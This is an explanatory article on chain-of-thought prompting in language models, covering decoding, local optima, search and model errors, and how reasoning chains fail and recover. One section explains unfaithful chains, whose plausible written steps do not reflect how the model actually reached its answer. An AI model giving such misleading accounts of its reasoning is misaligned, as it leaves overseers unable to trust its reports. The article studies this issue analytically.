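# Chain-of-thought prompting and local optima: why a single line of reasoning can be plausible, wrong and unfaithful

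## How language models reason in text, and the terms for judging it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, or chain for short. The technique dates from 2022, when it raised scores on arithmetic and logic problems by large margins. Many current models write chains without being asked.

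A language model writes a chain of thought piece by piece, and a piece that looks likely at the time can lead to a worse answer than one the model passed over would have. The finished chain may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer, even if it reads well and people tend to take it as an explanation. Both problems come from the way a language model produces text.

### One token at a time

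A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and most English tokens are roughly whole words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.77. The model produces all its text this way, including proofs.

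The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it as

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. In the toy example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. Products like this shrink fast. A chain of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 1 in 28,000 as a whole. So hardly any particular long chain is likely in absolute terms, and what one can usefully ask is whether a chain is more or less probable than its rivals.

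Training sets these probabilities. The model reads vast amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts it to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. During this stage, the model always predicts from the correct preceding text, even where its own guess would have been wrong. When it generates text itself, it continues from whatever it has already written, including any mistakes. For example, an error in the second line of a calculation becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the third. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *LLM Post-Training*, that uncorrected mistakes may cascade.

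### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A decoding method is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. It is deterministic, so the same question gives the same text every time. Picking the largest factor at each step does not guarantee the largest product of probabilities, since a token at 0.40 may lead only to low-probability continuations while another at 0.35 leads to a high-probability one. A chain of steps is a local optimum when each step looked best at the time but a better chain went through a step that looked worse.

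An exact search for the most probable text as a whole is infeasible, as Holtzman and colleagues note, because there are far too many possible texts. The common approximation is beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once. When they used it with GPT-2, a 2019 model, to continue a news story about unicorns, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. This was open-ended writing with no right answer, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. But it shows that a model can assign the highest probability to text that nobody wants.

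Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy model writes "all" 44 times in 100. The weakness here is the long tail of odd tokens. Each is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to derail a text. Temperature is the usual control. The network first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

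$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}.$$

With the toy scores from Jurafsky and Martin, the effect looks like this:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero, and a uniform random choice among tokens as it rises. Temperature changes the token probabilities at each step separately, regardless of where the step leads. Many experiments also use nucleus (top-p) sampling, a cut-off that Holtzman and colleagues proposed. It draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.95.

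### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They first showed the model a solved problem about tennis balls. When this example gave only a question and an answer, the model replied 27. When it also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

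The gains on whole test sets were large. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) quote the result for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Worked examples in the prompt raised its score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The paper also shows that a model can improve without examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%, though eight worked examples raised it further, to 48.7%.

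Their procedure shows why writing the steps down might help. It ran the model twice, first to produce the chain and then to produce the answer. The input for the second run was the question, the chain and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number. An ordinary chain works the same way in a single run, because every token the model writes joins the input for the next. The 3 is therefore already in the input when the model has to add 6. Without a chain, the model has to get from the apples to "9" in the computation behind a single short answer.

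Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations. The extra tokens might help only by allowing more computation, so they had models write a row of dots, as many as the characters in the equation needed, before answering. The chain might help only by bringing up relevant knowledge, in which case it should help as much after the answer as before it, so they tested that order too. On GSM8K, both variants scored about the same as no chain. Writing only an equation did not help much either, although it did on problems of one or two steps. These results suggest that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come before the answer. However, the results are averages over a test set, from two models of 2022, and don't show how much the answer to any single question depended on its chain.

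*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that chain-of-thought prompting gave strong gains mainly on mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, answering directly was almost as accurate as writing a chain unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with no chain. That threshold has been falling as developers train models specifically to write chains, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

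### Models that write chains unprompted

Since late 2024 the prompt has mattered much less, because developers now train models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before they answer. These are called reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had a base model write 16 attempts at each question. Attempts earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good chains, but its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times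 as frequent.

The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, not the steps, so it favoured sound reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning produced more correct answers. It did not directly reward an honest account of the process. R1-Zero's chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the released model. When it tested this reward on a smaller model, the text became more readable, mathematics scores held up and coding scores fell slightly, which suggests that making a chain easier to read can slightly reduce the model's performance.

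Prompting models like these to reason step by step helps little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models 198 doctoral-level science questions 25 times each. Adding "Think step by step" raised the scores of two OpenAI reasoning models by about 3 percentage points and lowered a Google reasoning model's score by about the same amount, while responses took 20–80% longer. Including worked examples in the prompt consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse.

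Chain-of-thought prompting is largely obsolete, but the single chain is still the basic unit of reasoning. A reasoning model may write "wait" and start again, but it is still generating one sequence, a token at a time, and the abandoned attempt stays in the input for every later token.

### Correct, valid, plausible, faithful

People call a chain of thought good for at least four reasons, and it is easy to misread results by confusing them. The answer may be correct. The steps may be valid, meaning each follows from the question and earlier steps. The chain may be plausible, meaning a reader finds it convincing. Or it may be faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer.

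In the apples problem, suppose a model writes "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 × 6 = 18, so the answer is 18", and it did get 18 from that multiplication. This chain is wrong but faithful, so a teacher can use it to find the bad step. Now suppose another model saw this problem so often in training that it recalls 9 from the question alone. It writes "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9", but would have answered 9 whatever steps it wrote. Its answer is correct, and its steps are valid and would convince any reader, but the chain is unfaithful.

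A third model could write exactly the same words and depend on them for its answer. Faithfulness is therefore a property of both the text and the process behind it, so rereading the text cannot establish it. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by changing a line of the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer and the model takes it as input, because a model does not necessarily use all the text in its input. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described the chain only as suggesting how the model might have arrived at an answer, and left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

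The other properties don't always occur together either, though the mismatches are less dramatic. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence and the other 48 were sound. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. On easy problems, a correct answer was therefore decent evidence of valid steps. The near misses are more worrying, because a reader who skims could well accept them. Wei and colleagues were judging logic and mathematics, so even the 48 sound chains are not evidence of faithfulness.

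### Scores and benchmarks

Most experiments score only the final answer, because a program can do that cheaply. The basic measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a single sample solves. Its companion pass@k is the share that at least one of k samples solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the number c that are correct, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

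$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.2, while pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The two measures can differ widely. Codex, their code-writing model, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For many problems, then, the model could write a correct solution but did not do so reliably. Reaching the higher figure requires a way to recognise a correct sample, in this case a set of automatic tests. Without such tests, one needs another way to choose, such as taking the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language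 Models*.

Temperature affects pass@1 and pass@100 differently. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since variety helps when one success is enough. DeepSeek's researchers avoided greedy decoding when testing reasoning models because it made long chains repetitive and scores unstable. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged pass@1 over multiple samples per problem (64 for AIME).

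Four kinds of test recur in the experiments on chains:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems like the one about the apples.
- MATH-500 has 500 harder mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty; DeepSeek-R1 already solved 97.3% of them in January 2025, so it no longer separates strong models well.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
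- Synthetic logic proofs are puzzles that a program builds from invented facts and rules ("every blick is a dax"), so that a model cannot lean on what it knows about the world and a checker can grade each step as well as the answer.

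## What it means for a chain of thought to be a local optimum

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, they wrote that it avoids the "local-optimality" of greedy decoding. In one of their examples, PaLM has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two chains sampled from the same model reached the correct answer, 25.

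In optimisation, a local optimum is a solution that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. It isn't obvious how this definition applies to a chain of thought. The bike example doesn't settle the question, because a sampled chain can be right and still be less probable than the greedy one. In that case, greedy decoding produces a worse answer even though its chain is the more probable of the two.

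### Three targets in one tree

Suppose a model has only five possible chains of thought for answering a question, each two steps long. The first step is A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6).

| First step | Probability of the second step | Answer | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.4) | 0.9 | 12 | 0.36 |
| A (0.4) | 0.1 | 15 | 0.04 |
| B (0.6) | 0.4 | 20 | 0.24 |
| B (0.6) | 0.3 | 15 | 0.18 |
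| B (0.6) | 0.3 | 15 | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding picks B, then the most likely continuation, and answers 20. That chain has a probability of 0.24. The most probable chain goes through A and answers 12, with a probability of 0.36. But the model would answer 15 most often, because three chains end there and their probabilities add up to 0.40, although none is above 0.18.

These are three different targets, and it is easy to slide from one to another. For a question $q$, a chain $r$ with steps $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and an answer $a$, they are:

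$$\text{greedy chain:}\quad r_t=\arg\max_{s}P(s\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})\ \text{ at each step } t$$

$$\text{most probable chain:}\quad \arg\max_{r,a}P(r,a\mid q)$$

$$\text{most probable answer:}\quad \arg\max_{a}\sum_{r}P(r,a\mid q)$$

The greedy chain in the tree, which starts with B, is a local optimum in a fairly literal sense, because changing only its second step lowers its probability from 0.24 to 0.18. Reaching the chain with probability 0.36 requires changing the first step to A. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a similar example with two-token texts and describes such first tokens as trapping the output in improbable continuations. Lowering the temperature makes this problem worse. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of B rises from 0.60 to 0.69, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole chains and rescaling them (a power distribution) would raise the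 probability of A from 0.40 to 0.52.

These numbers describe what the model is likely to write, not which answer is correct. The tree would look the same whether the right answer was 12, 15, 20 or something else. If the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, then 15 is the answer most likely to be correct, though it would still be wrong 60% of the time. Finding out whether they match requires testing the model on questions with known answers.

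The tree is also relevant to faithfulness. Forcing the model to start with A instead of B cuts the probability of answering 15 from 0.6 to 0.1, so the written step affects the answer. A bad step can make the model less likely to answer correctly only if the text influences the answer. That influence doesn't show that the text accurately describes the computation.

### Search errors and model errors

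Researchers in machine translation faced this problem long before chain-of-thought prompting. Their programs also searched for the most probable text under a model, and when a translation was wrong, the researchers wanted to know whether the search or the model had caused the error.

In *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation*, Germann, Jahr and colleagues (2004) define a search error as returning one translation when the model gives another a higher probability. Since the more probable translation may be worse, they split these errors further. A "deadly" search error returns a flawed translation when the most probable one was perfect, and a "fortuitous" one returns a perfect translation when the most probable one was flawed. On 101 eight-word French sentences, their fast decoder made 43 search errors, of which four were deadly and five fortuitous. In 33 of the others, both translations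 were flawed. A much slower decoder that made no search errors mistranslated 76 of the sentences, compared with 75 for the fast one.

The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a model error as the model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation. For chains of thought, it makes sense to keep "search error" for the harmful case, in which the better chain is also the more probable one and decoding fails to find it. The diagnosis for the tree then depends on the correct answer:

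| Correct answer | Greedy chain (20) | Most probable chain (12) | Most probable answer (15) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | wrong | right | wrong | search error |
| 15 | wrong | wrong | right | model error if one compares chains, but not if one compares answers |
| 20 | right | wrong | wrong | model error, which greedy decoding escapes by luck |

The remedy depends on which answer is correct. If it is 12, a better search is enough, because beam search with two candidates keeps both A and B after the first step and then finds the chain with probability 0.36. If it is 15, searching for a more probable chain won't help, but sampling many chains and taking the most common answer will. If it is 20, neither method works. However, the model writes 20 about a quarter of the time, so ten samples have a 94% chance of including it at least once, and a verifier that can recognise a correct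 solution could pick it out. Further training could also change the probabilities. If the correct answer is 18, no decoding method can reach it, because it appears nowhere in the tree.

### When the most probable output is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested whether model errors are rarer than search errors, as one might expect because a well-trained model should usually rate good text above bad. They used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This is feasible because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only get less probable as it grows. The program can drop it as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

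| Decoding method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU (overlap with a human translation, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and beam search produced decent translations only because they failed to find the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

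An empty output can score higher than a correct translation partly because its probability has a single factor, the probability of stopping immediately, while a 20-word translation has about 20. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) works through a German–English example using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With ordinary training, a correct translation scores about −0.40 per word, or −8.0 for 20 words, slightly higher than the empty output's −8.94. Label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence, lowers the score per word to −0.51. Over 20 words, that small drop brings the translation's score down to −10.2, below the empty output, whose score is now −9.41.

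On about half the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search produce translations of the same length as beam search did, and both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. So at a given length, the remaining search errors hardly affected quality.

Larger language models have the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on Meta's LLaMA-7B and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. These are small models by current standards, and the prompts were general instructions, not mathematics problems.

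Yoshida and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten junk texts. A model that learnt this data exactly would give each good abstract a lower probability than any of the junk texts, because the good abstracts are so numerous. A sample from the model would still almost never be junk. This counts as a "model error" by the definition above, but the real mistake is asking for the single most probable text.

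### What is being climbed?

The phrase "local optimum" suggests a climber stuck on a small hill. Germann and colleagues' fast decoder, which they also called greedy, climbed in this way. It started from a word-for-word translation of a French sentence, "Well heard, it talking a beautiful victory". It then tried every possible single edit, made the one that raised the probability most, and repeated this until no single edit raised it further. It ended with "Quite naturally, he talks about a great victory".

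Greedy decoding in a language model never compares two finished chains or revises one. It guarantees only that its chain is at least as probable as any chain that differs from it in the last token alone. In a deeper tree, changing a middle step and continuing from there might well raise the probability, so the greedy chain need not be a local optimum if its neighbours include chains that differ in earlier steps.

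That richer sense requires a definition of neighbouring chains. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, study a sampler that provides one by cutting a chain, keeping the part before the cut and rewriting the rest. In their picture, chains that share an approach, such as proof by induction, form a region. Most cuts only change details within the region, and moving to another approach requires a cut before the point where the chain committed to its current one. If that point is token 20 of a 1,000-token chain, a random cut falls early enough only about 2% of the time. The sampler can leave any region, since a cut can always fall at the very start, but it may take many attempts.

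A bigger difficulty with treating a chain as a local optimum is that decoding can only use probability, while the user wants a correct answer. Probability is a poor proxy for correctness in several situations. One is when chains differ in length, because a chain's raw probability is a product that every extra line of working lowers, even a line needed to reach the correct answer. When Wang and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by its raw probability, PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K. After they corrected the weights for length, it scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes.

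Probability also depends on wording. If a model can phrase a sound argument in a thousand ways, the argument's probability is spread over a thousand chains, and a worse argument with one stock phrasing can be more probable than any of them. If the two chains from B to 15 in the tree are the same argument in different words, their combined probability is 0.36, equal to that of the most probable chain. Translation has the same problem. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence, and the distinct ones together covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the languages. They call the single most probable translation "essentially arbitrary" and recommend basing the choice on the whole distribution. That is easier in mathematics, because chains with different wording still end in the same number and one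 can add their probabilities.

Even with these corrections, the model may give the worse chain a higher probability. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that probability often helps to tell which of a model's answers to different questions are correct, but is an unreliable guide among several answers to the same question, which is the choice a decoding method has to make. Searching harder can therefore make results worse in reasoning, as it did in translation. When Wang and colleagues widened beam search from one candidate to ten with UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of algebra questions fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. This is weak evidence about stronger models, because UL2 was close to guessing on these five-option questions and the width made little difference on an easier set of arithmetic problems.

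### Models that can go back

In the tree, choosing B rules out the answer 12. A reasoning model that chooses B and reaches 20 can still write "wait", try A and finish with 12. Formally, this is a longer path through a bigger tree, and greedy decoding still commits to every token, but committing to a token no longer commits the model to an answer. A bad first step may only add some extra text if the model later corrects it, which happens only some of the time in real chains.

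*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suits such models better, describing reasoning mathematically as a random walk among statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a cluster, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead to another cluster and have a small probability of order ε. With K clusters of about M statements each, the expected number of steps to the goal grows roughly as KM/ε, because the walk spends about 1/M of its time at a statement with an exit, takes the exit with a probability of about ε, and has to do this about K times.

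A chain in this model wanders among easy steps rather than getting stuck on a peak, and it may use up its token budget before it takes the hard step. Raising the probability of all unlikely steps wouldn't fix this, because many of them stay within the cluster. The model is a simplification. Each step depends only on the current statement, whereas a language model's next step also depends on everything it wrote before, including abandoned attempts. The walk also reaches the goal eventually, which isn't guaranteed for a real chain.

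Some real chains do get stuck permanently. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop? (2025)* reports that reasoning models often repeat the same text endlessly, especially under greedy decoding and at low temperatures. Within a family of models, the smaller ones looped more, and models trained on a larger "teacher" model's chains looped far more than the teacher did. Most models also looped more on harder AIME problems. Under greedy decoding, every token in such a loop is the most probable one given the text before it, and the chain never reaches an answer.

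## Where single chains go wrong and when they recover

A chain of thought can fail without containing a false statement, if a true one leads away from the answer. Telling this apart from an ordinary mistake requires checking every line, which is easiest with puzzles that a program can mark. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such puzzles for models of the GPT-3 generation. Those models are now outdated, but the puzzles show this kind of failure unusually clearly.

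### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Each puzzle gives some invented facts, such as "every dumpus is not hot", and one fact about an individual. The model has to judge whether a further statement is true, and only one proof shows whether it is. After seeing eight solved examples, the model wrote its own proof with greedy decoding. A program then translated each sentence into logic and compared it with the correct proof. A valid step counted as misleading if it followed from a step in the correct proof but was not itself part of that proof.

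In one puzzle, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, correctly deduced that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. No dumpus is hot, so one more step would have finished the proof. But dumpuses are also vumpuses, and the model instead wrote that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus. Both statements are true, but the puzzle has no facts about what numpuses are, so the proof could not continue from there. The model then made up a fact, "Numpuses are jompuses." Valid steps led from this back to "Alex is a zumpus", where the proof had started, and the model finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

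In five-step proofs with invented words, 93.2% of the steps were valid and 5.9% were invalid. Most failed proofs contained both misleading and invalid steps, as Alex's did, so Saparov and He looked for the first departure from the correct proof, which was usually a valid but misleading step. Smaller models were more likely to first go wrong by skipping a step or writing an invalid one.

Some proofs returned to the right path after a detour, but they did so less often the longer they had been off it. This could happen even if straying longer doesn't make it harder to return, because the detours that are easy to leave end early and the hard ones remain.

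A better search would have fixed these failures if the model had rated the correct proofs as more probable. To test this, Saparov and He sampled 40 proofs for each of 100 puzzles at a temperature of 0.7. They grouped proofs with the same logical steps, weighted each proof by its average probability per token, and chose the group with the highest total. The share of correct proofs was 0.56, compared with 0.545 for greedy decoding. With only 100 puzzles, the test could have missed a gain of several percentage points. The individual samples suggest why voting didn't help much. In a puzzle about whether Polly is angry, the typical probability per token was about 0.954 in a correct proof and 0.978 in a wrong one. Although the wrong proof had about one and a half times as many sentences, its total probability was probably still higher.

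These were therefore model errors, at least in the examples the paper examines, and Saparov and He conclude that searching for more probable proofs won't help with this kind of planning. They also tried prompts whose worked examples included wrong turns and recoveries, but the result was 0.55, again no real improvement.

### Where the first error falls

Reasoning models write much longer chains about much harder problems, and a simple program can't check them line by line. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1. They split its chains at blank lines and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to mark each segment that introduced an error preventing a correct final answer.

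More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the chain. In 43.5% of the failed chains, only one segment was invalid. After an error, the model kept working from the false result, often at great length. This text was usually coherent, so a reader who started halfway through might find nothing wrong.

The 30% figure makes the errors look earlier than they were, because failed chains were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the error. Suppose a model makes an error 3,000 tokens into a chain that would otherwise have ended at 6,000, and then keeps writing until 15,000. The error came halfway through the reasoning the problem needed, but only 20% of the way through the finished text.

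Errors also tended to start where the model's next-token probabilities were unusually spread out. The standard measure of this is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens share it. Zhu and colleagues found a spike at the start of an error, which suggests that the model could easily have written something else there. (They use such spikes to decide where to try alternative branches.)

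They tested this by returning to the last valid segment and sampling new continuations. In just over 20% of failed chains, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In the rest, none did, even though the marked error was gone. The model may have been unable to solve many of these problems. The paper doesn't compare these results with how often the model succeeded when it started again from the question, so it doesn't show whether the valid opening helped.

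*Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a larger model, Qwen3-4B, continued from just before the first error, 30.25% of its continuations were correct. This is a share of individual samples, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20%, which counts chains with at least one success. After further training, the model succeeded in 54.75% of continuations from the same openings. Many of the original failures therefore came from how the model continued, not from the text it started from.

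One can find where a chain goes wrong more directly, without a judge, by cutting it at several points, sampling many continuations from each, and counting how many reach the right answer. A step is decisive if the success rate changes sharply after it. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, did this at ten evenly spaced points in failed chains from Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, with 16 continuations at each point. In the chains they show, the success rate was high early on, then dropped sharply and stayed low, as expected after a decisive step. A few illustrative chains can't show how common this pattern is. A step can also be decisive without being false. For example, "Alex is a vumpus" would be decisive if few continuations from there reached the right answer.

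### Continuing from a failed attempt

If a bad start traps a model, a longer one should make recovery less likely. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ParaThinker* on the 2024 AIME, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues studied. They took the first 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of the model's own failed attempts and had it continue 16 times from each opening. Accuracy fell as the openings got longer. They call this "tunnel vision" and use it to argue for a system that reasons along several paths in parallel.

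However, the accuracy has to fall in this test. With none of the failed attempt, the model has its usual chance of success, and with all of it, the chance is zero. Let $V_t$ be the chance of reaching the right answer from the first $t$ tokens of a chain, and $V_0$ the chance from the question alone. Across all the chains that a model might write for a question, the average of $V_t$ is always $V_0$, because promising and unpromising openings balance out. Across the failed chains alone, the average is

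$$F_t=\frac{V_0-\mathbb{E}[V_t^2]}{1-V_0}.$$

As chains get longer, their chances of success spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises the average of $V_t^2$ and so lowers $F_t$. Similarly, football teams that went on to lose had, on average, a lower chance of winning at half-time than at kick-off, but that doesn't show they were trapped.

What matters is how fast the accuracy falls, and the natural way to judge this is a control with equally long openings from successful attempts at the same questions. If $S_t$ is the average chance of success from those openings, then for any one question

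$$S_t-F_t=1-\frac{F_t}{V_0}.$$

This gap measures how much of the outcome the first $t$ tokens have settled, starting at 0 and ending at 1. Suppose the right answer in the earlier tree of five chains is 12. After the first step, the chance of success averages 0.90 for chains that succeed and about 0.06 for those that fail, so this step settles 84% of the outcome. If the right answer is 15 instead, the averages are 0.55 and 0.30, and the first step settles only 25%. The curve for failed attempts falls in both cases.

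The control can be calculated from the failed attempts alone with the second formula, but only if the continuations use the same settings and token limits as the original attempts. Wen and colleagues also averaged over questions of very different difficulty, which complicates the calculation. Measuring openings from successful attempts would avoid both problems. Without that measurement, the result shows that continuing a failed attempt is worse than starting again, but it is weak evidence that the first few hundred tokens usually determine the answer.

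Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) come close to supplying the control in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut correct and wrong chains from five reasoning models after 75% of the text, regenerated the rest, and checked whether the same answer came back. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, correct answers came back 95.5% of the time and wrong answers 61.7%. Therefore, at most 38.3% of the continuations from wrong chains can have reached the correct answer, at least 57 percentage points less than from correct chains.

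By that stage, the text had settled much of the outcome. Across the models and tests, wrong answers came back between 14% and 62% of the time, and the other wrong chains ended in a different answer, though not always the right one. Comparing answers given with the chain and with the question alone shows the text's influence more directly. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic questions a model had answered wrongly, a related model repeated the wrong answer 12.8% of the time without the chain and 74.3% with it. Some of this may be copying, because the full chain contains the wrong answer. With only an opening part of the chain, which a filter had selected as probably sound, the figure was still 31.8%.

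### Recovery from disruptions

A very different picture comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took successful chains from nine reasoning models, disrupted them, and had each model continue its own chain. They made the changes at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. There were seven kinds of disruption:

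- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters scattered through the latest step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- a made-up mathematical fact
- the start of a chain about an unrelated topic

The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. In one example, a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War interrupted a chain about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the paragraph had nothing to do with its problem and went back to the number. Disruptions near the start did more damage than later ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least often. The strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time, even from five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

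Recovery often took a lot of extra text. The Wikipedia paragraph made chains 218–239% longer on average, depending on where it appeared. Two models, the smallest one and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, raised such averages considerably because their chains grew several-fold even after a correct step from another model. A wrong next step, the disruption most like an ordinary reasoning error, lengthened the other eight models' chains by only 9–32%.

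### Expressions of doubt

After a disruption, the models often wrote something like "Wait, that's not quite right". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify each of the next 20 sentences by whether it expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed such doubt. The share jumped after a disruption, especially a harmful one, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

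After writing "wait", a model is presumably more likely to check the previous line than to write another step that relies on it. The paraphrases provide some evidence that such expressions of doubt affect the answer. They kept the content but removed much of the hedging, which cut the share of doubtful sentences to about 7%. The models then continued in the same confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disruption. Most models' chains also became much shorter. But a paraphrase changes many things at once, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause.

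Adding doubt artificially is a cleaner test, with mixed results. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted "Wait" straight after each disruption. This raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the disruption was the start of an unrelated chain, placed early on, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. Doubt seems to help a model drop text that is obviously out of place, but the word "Wait" doesn't indicate which plausible step is wrong.

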